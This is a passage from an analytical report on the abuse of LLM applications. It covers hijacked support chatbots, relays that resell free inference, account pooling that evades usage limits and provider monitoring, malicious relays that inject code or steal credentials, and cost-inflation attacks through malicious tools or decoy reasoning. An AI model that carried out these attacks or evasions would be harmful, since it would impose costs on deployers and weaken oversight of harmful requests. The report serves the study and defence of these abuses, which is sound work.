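Rednote, known in Chinese as Xiaohongshu, had only a few days to build its translation feature. TechNode's *Xiaohongshu rolls out AI-powered translation feature, likely using GPT-4* (2025) reports that some staff had been working overtime since 13 January, and the feature went live on 18 January. Users soon suspected that it ran on a language model because it explained internet slang as well as translating it. Zhang and colleagues blame weak access controls for the exploitation that followed, which they call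 the first real-world exploitation of an LLM application through social media. Lasso had tested Amazon's chatbot six months earlier, so the claim holds only for social media.

*Machine Translation in the Wild* (Sui He, 2026) collected comments under Rednote's 11 official posts about its translator. Of the 6,723 comments left after cleaning, it identified 679 as attempts to test the translator. In a hand-analysed sample of 136, most were ordinary phrases, slang abbreviations or coded text, and only a small subset contained instructions to the model. Rednote later restricted this use.

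These figures cover only public comments, not private messages, but they suggest that most users were playing with the translator rather than looking for a free assistant. Some of the play was within the translator's scope. *Xiaohongshu's new translation feature*, a syndicated article, describes users moving from a simple translation to lines of poetry and Morse code, but one of Rednote's own posts had invited people to decode a string of symbols.

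It is unclear who ran the model and therefore who paid for it. According to its privacy policy, Rednote passes text to a "translation service provider", but other researchers have described a translation model built for the platform.

Google had the same problem after it moved Google Translate to its Gemini models in late 2025. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports that users could get the service to answer a question instead of translating it, and that one well-known jailbreaker went beyond harmless questions. Translation services are especially exposed because the text to be translated can itself be an instruction.

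### Chipotle's Pepper

The restaurant chain Chipotle launched its chatbot, Pepper, in 2020 to take orders. In March 2026 a post went viral that appeared to show Pepper answering programming questions. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) credits the post to Nishant Hooda, chief executive of Docket. The same article lists Docket among companies offering tools to test chatbots, so Hooda had a commercial interest in the subject. According to CX Foundation, by 24 March Chipotle had stopped Pepper from holding irrelevant conversations.

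Two weeks later, Chipotle's communications manager, Sally Evans, told CIO that the post was Photoshopped and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not write code. CIO asked what Pepper did use and why Chipotle thought the image was fake, but Evans did not answer. The post's apparent author did not reply to CIO either.

Two developers then built software on Pepper. *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (Wright, 2026), a Gizmodo article, describes how Maksim Soltan worked out how Pepper's chat function communicated with Chipotle's servers and published a way for other programs to use it. Rob Dezendorf, a self-described creative technologist in Brooklyn, then connected Pepper to an open-source coding program, added Chipotle's brand colours and released the result as ChipotlAI Max. Vercel cites the tool as a recent example of inference theft. According to Wright,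 Chipotle quickly changed its product so that outsiders could no longer use Pepper this way. The article includes no new statement from the company.

Evans may well have been right that the image in the March post was fake, since nobody has shown publicly that it was real. But Evans's claim that Pepper could not code is hard to reconcile with a coding tool that ran on it. According to the project's own description, quoted in *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026), Pepper ran on Amelia, a conversation system from the software company IPsoft, and not on Claude or GPT. Wright also names Amelia. A scripted chatbot from 2020 could not write new Python programs, so if the developers are right, Chipotle or its supplier must have added a generative model at some point, and Chipotle's press office may not have known.

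The evidence for the tool has gaps too. Dezendorf built on Soltan's work, so their accounts are not independent, and Wright, Vercel and Downes do not describe running the tool. The project had 824 stars by 4 June, but users can star a project without using it. Still, Pepper probably answered programming questions in the spring of 2026, because Chipotle would have had little reason to shut the developers out of a chatbot that could only take food orders. An outside tester could have checked this before the change, but it is now too late.

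### McDonald's

A nearly identical story about McDonald's spread soon afterwards. Posts on LinkedIn, Instagram and X claimed that its support assistant, supposedly named Grimace, would debug Python, and one urged readers to stop paying $20 a month for Claude. The claim drew 1.6 million views on X, according to a summary by Grok, X's chatbot.

Fast Company noticed that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. A single unnamed source familiar with the matter told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that McDonald's believed the screenshots and videos were fraudulent. McDonald's was investigating itself, and the Chipotle case is a reason not to take such denials on trust. But nobody seems to have published a test showing that the exploit worked, so deployers and regulators should not count the McDonald's case as an incident.

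### Cases since June

Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (August 2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard into services that sell access to leading models at about a tenth of the normal price. Lenhard found that their sources included poorly built support chatbots, free credits on new accounts, and payments that fraudsters later reversed. Hackaday does not name any company whose chatbot was used this way.

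Claire Vo is the sole founder of ChatPRD, an AI product for product managers. In *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder* (Vo, 2026), published in November, she puts her losses over the past year at tens of thousands of dollars. Fraudsters signed up for free trials in bulk, resold promotional codes and put the product behind relays. They also attached their own connector, which kept the product computing around the clock. Vo found that she had been paying for work on maps for the video games Roblox and Fortnite. She has since ended free trials.

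Building game maps is clearly outside the scope of a tool for product managers. But the fraudsters got in through free accounts, so Vo would still have paid for the trials even if the model had refused every off-topic request.

### Theft, prank or the deployer's own fault

Much off-topic use is a joke. In January 2024 a customer who could not reach a human at the parcel company DPD got its chatbot to swear and write a poem about how bad DPD was. DPD blamed a faulty system update. Dezendorf told Wright that ChipotlAI Max also began as a joke and that he had hoped Chipotle would propose a marketing collaboration.

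But Dezendorf also argued more seriously that people want far more computing power for AI than they can afford. Dawn.fi's *Projekti käyttää ravintoloiden chatbotteja (luvatta) ilmaisina koodaajien työkaluina* (2026), a Finnish report on the project, describes how programmers who used to pay around €20 a month for AI help suddenly faced bills of hundreds or even thousands of euros. These costs explain the demand, but they are a weak reason to pass the bill to a restaurant chain. Dawn.fi calls the practice inference theft and advises readers to run a model on their own computers instead.

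Others blame the companies. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CIO that these firms had deployed general-purpose computing labelled as customer service, and that what followed was a consequence of that choice, not misuse. Nik Kale, who works on AI security for an industry coalition, compared a system prompt to a velvet rope and an unguarded chatbot to an open Wi-Fi network on which a neighbour mines cryptocurrency. The Wi-Fi comparison supports both sides, since the network's owner was careless but the neighbour still took something.

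Retail chatbots also have to serve anonymous visitors, so companies cannot simply require a login. In the developer's commentary *They Charge for Guac but Give Away AI*, Lockhart (2026) points out that a restaurant cannot ask people to create an account and verify an email address just to check the calories in a meal. Lockhart still thinks deployers should protect their computing budgets in other ways.

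Some think the problem is too small to matter. *This problem might not need a solution*, a column published the day after CIO's article, suggests that companies might do best to ignore the freeloaders and concentrate on serving customers. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group doubted that many people would bother with a support chatbot when they could use ChatGPT for free. Kale replied that free accounts soon reach their limits, while many company chatbots have none. St-Maurice was more worried about what off-topic answers reveal, because an attacker who gets free code will wonder what else the chatbot might do.

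The lawyers Wright interviewed doubted that ordinary use of a public chatbot breaks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers. Joseph DeMarco, a cybercrime lawyer, compared such use to taking too many free cheese samples at Costco. However, the law is not fully settled. The US Supreme Court narrowed what it means to exceed authorised access in *Van Buren*, but according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Web scraping battle tests the boundaries of CFAA* (2021), the decision left open exactly what counts as access without authorisation.

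Chipotle could also sue over its terms of use, which forbid altering its services except as needed for their intended purpose. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, told Wright that rerouting the chatbot into a coding tool is clearly not customer support. But damages would be hard to prove, because the service is open to the public and the activity barely affected Chipotle's costs.

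DeMarco's comparison fits a visitor who types a programming question into the chat window, since the visitor uses the interface the company offered and the answer may cost a cent or two. It fits ChipotlAI Max much less well, because that tool bypassed the interface and let a program send requests automatically. Dezendorf also published instructions for doing the same to other companies' chatbots. Lev-Aritz sees the main legal risk in those instructions, because inviting others to take part is evidence of intent. She said that every developer who adds a chatbot joins the scheme, and every company added could also sue. Dezendorf told Wright that the project was "definitely not legal" and that others should not copy it.

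## How an application is turned into a model service for others

ChipotlAI Max connected a coding program to a restaurant's support chatbot. A support chatbot takes short messages from a person in a chat window, while a coding program sends long, structured requests to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A relay converts between the two formats, and once someone has written it, any number of people can use the chatbot as if it were a model they had paid for.

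### What a relay does with a request

Most relays accept requests in the formats that the large providers publish for their own customers. A program written for one of those providers will therefore work with the relay once its user changes the address and the access key. Suppose someone has built a relay on the kitchenware shop's chatbot, and a customer of that relay asks a coding program to fix a bug:

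1. The relay checks the customer's key, which the relay's operator issued, and whether the customer has credit left.
2. It picks a way into the chatbot, either a new anonymous session or one of the accounts the operator holds.
3. It recasts the request. The coding program sends standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools, but the chatbot takes one message at a time, so the relay merges everything into a single message. If the shop's system prompt rules out programming, the relay also has to add wording that gets past it.
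4. It sends the message the way the shop's own chat window would.
5. It collects the answer, which often arrives in fragments, converts it into the format the coding program expects, and records the tokens to charge for.

A coding program also needs the model to request tools, such as one that opens a file on the customer's computer, but the shop's chatbot has no such tool. The relay can have the model write each tool request as ordinary text, then convert that text into a structured request for the customer's program, which opens the file. This lets a chatbot that can only send text control an agent on the customer's computer.

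Much ordinary business software relays requests, and Hackaday points out that relaying is not shady in itself. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a legitimate router checks the caller, chooses a provider account from a pool, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, returns the answer and records the tokens used. Companies use such routers to reach several providers through one connection. Whether relaying is abusive depends on where the operator gets the model access.

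### Many customers behind a few accounts

Vercel calls the converting software an adapter and describes it as a one-time engineering cost. Each further customer costs the operator almost nothing, because the deployer pays for the inference. Customers log in to the adapter rather than the deployer's application, so a login check at the application can identify the adapter's account but not the customers using it.

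Pooling gets round usage limits, which usually apply to each account or each internet address. If an application allows every account L messages a day and the relay holds n accounts, the relay can send

total = n · L

messages a day without any account exceeding its limit. With 200 accounts and a limit of 50, that makes 10,000 messages. The relay only has to keep track of which accounts have some allowance left. Operators spread traffic over internet addresses in the same way, by renting residential proxies, services that send traffic out through ordinary household connections. A limit per address then has little to count.

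The cost of creating accounts limits this business. Okta found a reseller that pooled cloud accounts carrying free introductory credit, $100 in one case, and charged its customers 5–15% of the official price. An account with $100 of credit therefore brings in $5 to $15, and the reseller profits only if the account costs less than that to open or buy. This explains why the trade depends on automated sign-ups. A status page that the reseller's operators had left open showed 881 users.

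Automation also makes the accounts hard to catch in time. Sands, an executive at the payments company Stripe, told Fortune (2026) that fraudsters sign up at several AI companies and have agents use up the tokens in minutes, before an anti-fraud team can investigate. Hou and colleagues cite a Stripe analysis that found suspected multiple-account abuse in 7.4% of sign-ups at AI companies. They also cite a report that attackers opened thousands of accounts on Kilo Code, a coding tool, to collect free credits, then resold the accounts or sent other people's requests through them.

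### 513 freeloading projects

The broadest measurement of relays so far comes from Hou and colleagues, who published their study in November 2026. They call the practice LLM service freeloading and define it as repackaging free inference, meant for a product's website or its own program, into an independent API, an interface that other software can call. For a piece of software E, a service P, one of that service's channels c (such as its web page) and an interface a, the definition reads:

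LSF(E) ⇔ there are P, c and a such that FreeAccess(E, P, c) ∧ Expose(E, a) ∧ Repackage(E, P, c, a).

E must obtain free inference from P through c, offer its own interface, and answer requests to that interface with what P returns. The definition covers free tiers, trials and promotional credits. It excludes attacks meant only to run up costs, and relays that run only on paid subscriptions, developer keys or models on the operator's own hardware. The three conditions are technical and do not depend on whether the service allows the practice, so the researchers reviewed the services' terms separately.

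The researchers checked 100 projects by hand on GitHub, the largest public host of program code, and found that 76 met the definition. They based 24 searches on what those 76 had in common and found 5,181 distinct projects. Removing lists and tutorials left 5,032, of which 1,216 offered an interface in one of three common formats. An AI coding agent traced the code of these 1,216 and found 767 that passed the caller's text to a model and returned its answer. Of those, 510 used free access.

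The researchers then checked all 510 projects by hand and confirmed 507. They also checked 100 of the rejected projects and found two that belonged in the set. If that rate held for all of the roughly 4,500 rejected, the search missed about 90 projects, though a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. Adding the first 76 projects and removing duplicates gave a final count of 513. These projects contained 1,588 paths from a relay's interface to a service and back, which led to 64 services.

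Developers created 477 of the 513 projects (93.0%) in 2026, about half of them between August and October. The growth is real but smaller than these figures suggest. Ninety of the projects share code history with one another, so some are copies. Of the 199 projects that the researchers could follow for three months after the month of creation, 110 had no further changes. The count also omits older relays that their developers have deleted from GitHub. Half the projects had at most one star, GitHub's form of a bookmark, while the ten most popular held 89.0% of all stars, so a few well-maintained programs probably carry most of the traffic.

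More than half the projects (264) used the free web version of at least one of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT. The 64 services include Chipotle's Pepper, but most are general assistants, search tools and coding tools. The study therefore mostly measures freeloading on products that answer almost anything, and provides little evidence about narrow-purpose support chatbots.

### Why most of these relays need no jailbreak

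On 1,322 of the 1,588 paths (83.2%), the relay reproduces the requests that the product's own website or program would send. On 228 it operates a web browser, and on 38 it controls the product's official program. Some projects count several times because they offer the same service through slightly different interfaces. When Hou and colleagues merged these near-duplicates for the 15 most-used services, reproduced requests still made up 452 of 565 combinations (80%).

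The researchers sorted what the relays do into 30 mechanisms, none of which bypasses a model's safety rules. Half the paths (794) rewrite the prompt or the conversation history, mainly to suit a product that expects different input. Another 287 imitate the identifying details of the official program, and 195 handle website challenges meant to keep bots out. On 210 paths, the relay turns text into tool requests as described above.

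Most of these paths need no jailbreak. ChatGPT will write a Python script for any visitor, so the relay only has to look like one. The operator takes an allowance meant for one person and uses it to serve other people's software. Better safety training and stricter system prompts do not prevent this, just as they do not prevent the use of stolen keys. The operator needs a jailbreak only when the relay runs through a restricted application, such as the kitchenware shop's.

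The relay pools accounts, selecting or rotating among them, on 304 paths (19.1%). The rest use a single account or none at all. One project in the study creates the kind of anonymous identity that ChatGPT gives to visitors who have not logged in. It then prepares a session, sends the question, and combines the fragments of the reply into one answer. Its users need no ChatGPT account, so OpenAI has no customer account to suspend.

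A second project pools free accounts for Antigravity, Google's coding tool. For each request, it picks the first account with allowance left for the chosen model and hands the task to a component of Google's own software running under that account. The project then repeatedly checks for new text and passes it on until the task ends.

Some developers of these tools dislike how others use them. In April 2026, for example, the maintainer of a relay for DeepSeek raised concerns about operators who registered accounts in bulk and used the project to serve other people.

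### What the terms of service prohibit

Hou and colleagues found usable terms for 62 of the 64 services. Of those, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the five practices below. The counts in the table also include conditional restrictions, such as a ban only on commercial resale.

| Practice | Services that restrict it (of 62) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automated access, by script or unofficial program | 57 | 91.9% |
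| Passing the service on to others | 50 | 80.6% |
| Getting round usage limits | 49 | 79.0% |
| Sharing an account | 48 | 77.4% |
| Opening several accounts or claiming free allowances repeatedly | 35 | 56.5% |

Twelve services did not mention passing the service on, but eleven of those prohibited something else that a relay does. Only a little over half restricted multiple accounts, which pooling depends on. A deployer that offers free accounts can add a sentence to its terms restricting multiple accounts. This won't stop a fraudster, but it gives the company clear grounds to close the accounts.

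Tencent bans redistribution outright in the international terms for two of its AI tools, but restricts it only under certain conditions in the Chinese personal editions. The researchers reported all 513 projects to GitHub and notified the 64 services. GitHub had already put a warning about malicious content on two of the project pages the researchers visited.

### The April 2026 attack on a documentation chatbot

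Vercel has published the most detailed account of an attack on a company's own chatbot. The assistant on its documentation site answers developers' questions using Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly cheap model. On 12 April 2026, traffic to the assistant rose to about ten times its normal level and peaked at 1,300 requests a minute. At that rate, the model would have cost more than $10,000 a day. The requests came through residential proxies, so rate limits per IP address were ineffective.

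Vercel was already running its bot detector, BotID, on every request to the assistant. BotID blocked more than 10,000 requests in the first minutes of the spike, and traffic was back to normal within 24 hours. Vercel argues that a check at the start of each session would have failed, since the attacker could have passed it once and then sent hundreds of thousands of requests.

The $10,000 is a projection, and the real loss was probably much smaller. At the peak rate the assistant would receive

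1,300 × 1,440 = 1,872,000 requests a day,

which puts the cost of each request at about half a cent. Vercel counted "hundreds of thousands" of bot requests over two days. Even 900,000 of them would have cost less than $5,000 if every one had reached the model, and the detector stopped many. The peak therefore cannot have lasted long. A deployer without such a check, or one using an expensive model, would have fared worse.

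Vercel sells BotID, and its account of the attack ends with instructions for installing it. No outsider has confirmed the figures, and Vercel does not say how many attack requests got through. It also does not say what the requests contained, so it is unclear whether the attacker was reselling the assistant's answers or using them directly. The traffic is consistent with a relay, since it was heavy, consistently targeted one endpoint and was disguised to look like many separate visitors.

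### Transfer stations

In China, people call commercial relays transfer stations. Anthropic does not offer its models there, and OpenAI does not serve the country directly. A transfer station is a server outside China that accepts a developer's requests and forwards them as if they came from its own location. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, a 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes customers ranging from students and hobbyists to companies. They pay in yuan through the usual Chinese payment apps and need neither a foreign credit card nor software to get past the country's internet filter.

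Few participants run the whole operation. Some merchants register accounts in bulk, others supply foreign phone numbers for sign-up checks, and programmers study the providers' software for changes in how it detects abuse. The station in the middle cycles accounts before the provider flags them and sells wholesale to smaller resellers. When a provider shuts one station down, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian reports that a replacement can be running within hours.

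Suppliers also try to get around identity checks, such as the government ID and live selfie that Anthropic began asking some users for in April 2026. They can use AI-generated documents and faces. They also recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to pass the checks in person, according to Qian, who relies here on informal conversations and desk research.

Many buyers are attracted mainly by the low prices. Qian gives a usual rate of one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, or about 14% of the official price at seven yuan to the dollar. skybrian's *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* quotes a more extreme offer from Lenhard's investigation: 425 yuan for $3,333 of Anthropic credit. That is 0.13 yuan per dollar, less than 2% of the official price. (Lenhard's article describes it as $0.13 of usage per dollar spent, which seems to mix up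 the currencies.) An operator selling at such a price must be paying almost nothing for access, delivering something cheaper, or making its money another way.

Besides collecting free credits, operators resell other people's unused allowances, exploit educational discounts, and split a $200-a-month flat-rate subscription among several users. Some use stolen credit cards. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, emphasises the use of stolen access keys and has seen attackers plug an exposed key into a transfer station within minutes. It also found that a station can make tens of millions of calls a day.

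It is unknown how much of the supply comes from company chatbots. Lenhard names them as one source among several but, as Willison (2026) notes, relied mainly on one thread in a Chinese-language forum. Qian and Unit 42 do not mention them. Chatbots are probably a small source today, since most of the 513 freeloading projects used general assistants, and a support chatbot gives a worse product than a free account with the same model.

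Lenhard expects abuse to move to applications as providers' identity checks make free accounts harder to open. The relay market is already well organised, with price-comparison sites and affiliate schemes, and the ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracks draw 3.6 million website visits a month. Willison had already hesitated to put his own LLM applications online for fear of a large bill, and the market has made him more cautious because so many people can now profit from a new unprotected endpoint.

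Relays also weaken a safeguard that providers and regulators rely on. A provider that detects a dangerous request can suspend the account that sent it, but that account belongs to the relay, and any of the relay's customers may have made the request. Qian adds that someone could split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and send them through different accounts, so no single account shows the pattern.

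### What the buyers get

A customer of a transfer station requests a particular model and receives text labelled with that model's name. The operator controls both where the request goes and how the reply is labelled, so it can send the request to a cheaper model and keep the difference in cost.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tried to measure how often this happens by studying what they call shadow APIs, services that sell indirect access to well-known models, get round the provider's regional limits and do not disclose their source. In papers from two large AI conferences in 2024, 21 of the 92 research projects that called a commercial model used at least one such service. The researchers then traced the services' addresses to other projects and found 17 services in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of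 the 17 services, and four have since closed.

The researchers then tested eight models at each of three popular services between September and December 2025, or 24 combinations. Their main method, fingerprinting, sends a model a set of chosen questions and compares the style of its answers with those of known models. It was right 96% of the time in trials where the researchers knew the true model. Eleven of the 24 combinations (45.83%) did not match the advertised model. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 looked like a small open Chinese model. In four of the eleven mismatches, though, the answers resembled a newer or larger model from the same company, so a mismatch did not always mean that the buyer got something worse.

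Services whose model fingerprint matched the official one could still give worse answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on medical exam questions through the official service but about 37% through all three shadow services, even though its fingerprint matched at all three. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the operators used the real model but switched off or cut back its reasoning to save money. Qian cites the drop as evidence of model swapping across 17 services, a stronger claim than the study makes.

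Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, ran a newer test with 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They wrote questions that the official models answered correctly and cheaper models tended to miss, and put each question to every relay five times. Nine relays gave answers that differed clearly from the official ones. In the worst case, the supposed Claude Opus 5 got 41% of the questions right, while the real one got 100%. The researchers caution that changed settings or added instructions can also cause a difference, so it does not prove that the relay swapped the model.

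Their test could also miss a relay that replaced only some of the answers. In a simulation, they replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, and the test detected this only 4.0% of the time. When they repeated the measurements 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a warning.

*Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market*, a brief from the company BazaarLink, reports a much lower rate. BazaarLink found signs of substitution at 10 of 171 reseller endpoints over 14 days, and persistent signs at only 2 of the 149 it could judge. It set its own criteria for what counts as a sign, and a stricter threshold finds fewer cases. The three measurements also covered different services at different times. A buyer can conclude that substitution happens often enough to matter, but cannot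 tell how likely it is at a given relay.

It is unclear whether paying more protects buyers. Wu and colleagues found differences at seven of ten cheap relays and at two of ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, a gap that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy, but they compared only 24 combinations from three services. Wu's sample left out much of the Chinese market because it excluded relays that take only cryptocurrency or have no English interface.

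Some relays also inflate the bill. For identical requests, five of the 20 reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. Wu and colleagues could compare account balances before and after at one of the five, and found that the buyer had paid for the extra tokens. They could not tell whether the relay had added hidden text or miscounted. For the programming job priced earlier, which has 50,000 input tokens, an extra 60,000 would more than double the input charge and reduce a 70% discount on input to about 34%.

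Everything a customer sends passes through the operator's server in readable form, including source code, documents and any passwords in them. Qian reports that, according to several Chinese developers, operators use cheap tokens to attract customers and make their real profit from the recorded conversations. Records of a strong model solving real programming problems are valuable for training other models. Nobody has verified that operators sell such records systematically, and customers cannot check, because a relay gives the same answers whether or not it stores their messages.

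Agents face a more direct danger because they act on the responses they receive. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid and 400 free relays and found that nine inserted malicious code into responses. Seventeen relays used or tried out cloud credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet. Wu and colleagues found no inserted code in 3,332 responses, but they sent single, harmless requests without credentials, which would not trigger a relay that attacks only worthwhile targets. Four of the relays they tested did return tool requests even though the researchers had switched tools off, but none did so in the second round.

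A relay's operator may not know where its traffic ends up. Liu, Shou and colleagues set up poorly secured servers as decoys, which drew 2 billion tokens of billed use. The traffic came from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running without asking its user to approve each step, so whoever controlled the server could have run commands on the user's computer.

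## Attacks that make an application waste computation

A relay's customers want the model's answers, but other attackers want only to run up the victim's bill (the denial of wallet introduced earlier) or to take up so much capacity that legitimate users wait or get no reply (denial of service). Which one a deployer suffers depends largely on how it obtains its model. If it rents a model by the token, the provider can usually handle the extra work and bills the deployer for it. If it runs an open model on its own machines, its cash costs change less, but all its users get slower answers.

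OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks, treats both attacks as one risk, "Unbounded Consumption", in its Top 10 for LLM Applications. This risk rose from tenth place to sixth in the current edition, from August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, an application is vulnerable when it allows excessive, uncontrolled inference, which lets attackers disrupt the service, impose unsustainable costs or clone the model.

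The previous version of the entry, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, already listed denial of wallet as an example, along with floods of oversized inputs and the copying of a model through its answers. The new version emphasises unequal costs. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes its warning that attackers can trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes the change to reasoning models, models that handle images as well as text, and agents that turn one request into many. Both companies report OWASP's advice that limiting the number of requests is no longer enough.

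The higher rank is weak evidence that these attacks have become more common. OWASP based three quarters of the ranking on a vote among practitioners and one quarter on the 7,714 recorded incidents it had collected. The entry also covers stolen credentials, so its rank partly reflects theft.

### The cost of one request

The provider bills input and output tokens at separate prices, so an attacker can raise the cost of a request through either. Amplification is the cost of an attacker's request divided by the cost of a normal one:

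A = C_attack / C_normal.

On OpenAI's small 2024 model, the kitchenware shop's parcel question (1,500 tokens in, 200 out) costs $0.000345. If a visitor gets the chatbot to write 16,384 tokens instead, the output is 82 times as long, but the total cost is only 29 times as high, about one cent, because the input costs the same as before. The visitor types one message in either case. MITRE describes this kind of imbalance as "asymmetric" in its catalogue of software weaknesses, because the adversary makes a product consume excessive resources without investing equivalent work.

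The amount of computation wasted is the number of requests multiplied by the computation each one uses. A rate limit restricts the number of requests, so an attacker who cannot send more has a reason to make each one use more computation.

Most experiments report amplification in output tokens, tool calls or seconds, which are easier to count than money. These ratios are not interchangeable. A hundredfold rise in tool calls can raise the bill by a much smaller factor, and any ratio looks large if the normal request was tiny.

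### Why agent loops are expensive

An agent's software normally sends the model the whole conversation again at every step, including the results of earlier tool calls. Suppose the starting context is n tokens long and each step adds d tokens. Step i then reads n + (i − 1)d tokens, and over k steps the deployer pays for

kn + dk(k − 1)/2

input tokens. With n = 5,000, d = 2,000 and k = 30, that is 150,000 + 870,000 = 1,020,000 tokens, against 5,000 for a single step. The conversation itself is never longer than 63,000 tokens. The deployer pays for most of it many times over.

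Many providers reduce this cost by charging less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed at the start of an earlier request. In an agent loop, almost everything except the newest step can qualify. If c is the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price, the bill is equivalent to

n + (k − 1)d + c · [kn + dk(k − 1)/2 − n − (k − 1)d]

full-price tokens. The table uses c = 0.1 as an illustration and assumes that the cache works at every step.

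| Steps | Input tokens processed | Equivalent at full price, with caching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 45,000 | 16,200 |
| 30 | 1,020,000 | 158,700 |
| 60 | 3,840,000 | 494,700 |

Caching cuts the input bill for 30 steps by 84%. It also reduces amplification. An attacker who stretches a 5-step job to 30 steps multiplies the input cost by about 23 without caching and by about 10 with it. Even with caching, doubling the steps from 30 to 60 triples the input bill. The discount does not apply to output, and it disappears if the application changes something near the beginning of the context, such as a timestamp.

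In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how much this repeated billing can cost. They assumed that an attacker controls an outside tool the agent already uses, such as a document search. Many agents connect to such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The malicious tool returned plausible results padded with extra text and encouraged further calls. The researchers ran 243 sessions, some harmless, on six model families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3.

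Their headline figure is an amplification of 14,293, which they calculate by dividing all input tokens in the session by those in the first call. The first user message was only 2 to 10 tokens long, so the denominator was small. By the same measure, the harmless 30-step job in the table has an amplification of 204.

The 69 attack sessions with a listed price cost an average of $0.82, about 59 times the $0.014 average for nine harmless sessions. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, and the most expensive harmless session cost $0.025. These figures use the listed input price for all input, so cache discounts could lower them.

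The attacks' effect depended heavily on whether the model kept going. Llama 3.3 stopped within two turns in all nine runs of the bluntest attack, and input reached only 23 times that of the first call. With a subtler version on the same model, it reached 386 times. In a separate experiment, which priced cached input at its own rate, keeping every tool result in full raised the average cost by 21% to 36% compared with deleting or summarising older results. But on tasks that needed earlier results, agents completed only 2 of 12 with each of two providers when those results were deleted, compared with 10 and 11 when they were summarised.

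### Very long outputs

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov et al., 2020) describes inputs that raise a neural network's energy use and slow its answers. Later researchers applied the idea to language models, making them write far more than the user needed. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) compares several such attacks, including Engorgio, which needs access to the model's internals, and Auto-DoS, which needs only the ability to send messages. An outsider can therefore use Auto-DoS against a rented closed model, but cannot optimise Engorgio on it directly.

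An answer to one message cannot be longer than the maximum output that the deployer or provider allows per call. If the shop set that limit at 1,000 tokens, the longest answer to a parcel question would cost 2.4 times as much as a normal one instead of 29 times. Many of these attacks are also easy to notice because the model produces pages of irrelevant text.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested a version for agents, in which the malicious tool's results led the model to write long analyses and summaries. They ran it 19 times on models that supported it, but only three runs had a listed price. Those three cost $0.29 on average, about 21 times the average harmless session, though the median was $0.06. Their attacks that padded the input directly cost $1.43 on average. Three runs are too few for a firm comparison, but the gap fits how the loop is billed. The deployer pays for an output token once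 when the model writes it and again each time a later step reads it.

### Inflated hidden reasoning

Providers generally bill a reasoning model's intermediate steps as output, even when the user sees only the final answer, so an attacker can raise the cost without lengthening the reply. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) did this by adding a demanding decoy problem that the model works through before answering the user's question.

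They placed the decoys in documents, but Zhou and colleagues put them in the user's message, which is closer to what a chatbot's visitor could do. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 261 questions from ToolBench, a tool-use benchmark. The table also shows results for their own attack, which uses a malicious tool. The percentages under each attack count a question only if the attack took effect and the model still completed the user's task.

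| Model | Normal output tokens | With decoy reasoning | With malicious tool | Task completed normally | Decoy succeeded | Tool attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 260 | 389 | 81,830 | 98.1% | 99.6% | 96.2% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 638 | 8,743 | 65,273 | 94.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 12,580 | 63,694 | 95.0% | 57.5% | 83.1% |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 1,453 | 61,354 | 90.8% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
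| Llama-DeepSeek 70B | 197 | 725 | 65,546 | 86.6% | 91.4% | 78.9% |
| Seed 32B | 1,298 | 4,223 | 85,037 | 90.4% | 83.6% | 84.3% |

Decoys increased output by factors ranging from 1.5 for Llama 3.3 to 20 for GLM-4.5-Air. The attack barely affected Llama 3.3, probably because it has no separate reasoning stage. GLM-4.5-Air also completed far fewer tasks, so users would have noticed something wrong.

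A deployer can avoid this family of attacks almost entirely by using a model without extended reasoning for simple work. If the work needs reasoning, a cap on output that includes the hidden steps limits the cost of each call. If the cap is too low, the model may use all its tokens on reasoning and have none left for the answer.

### Repeated tool calls

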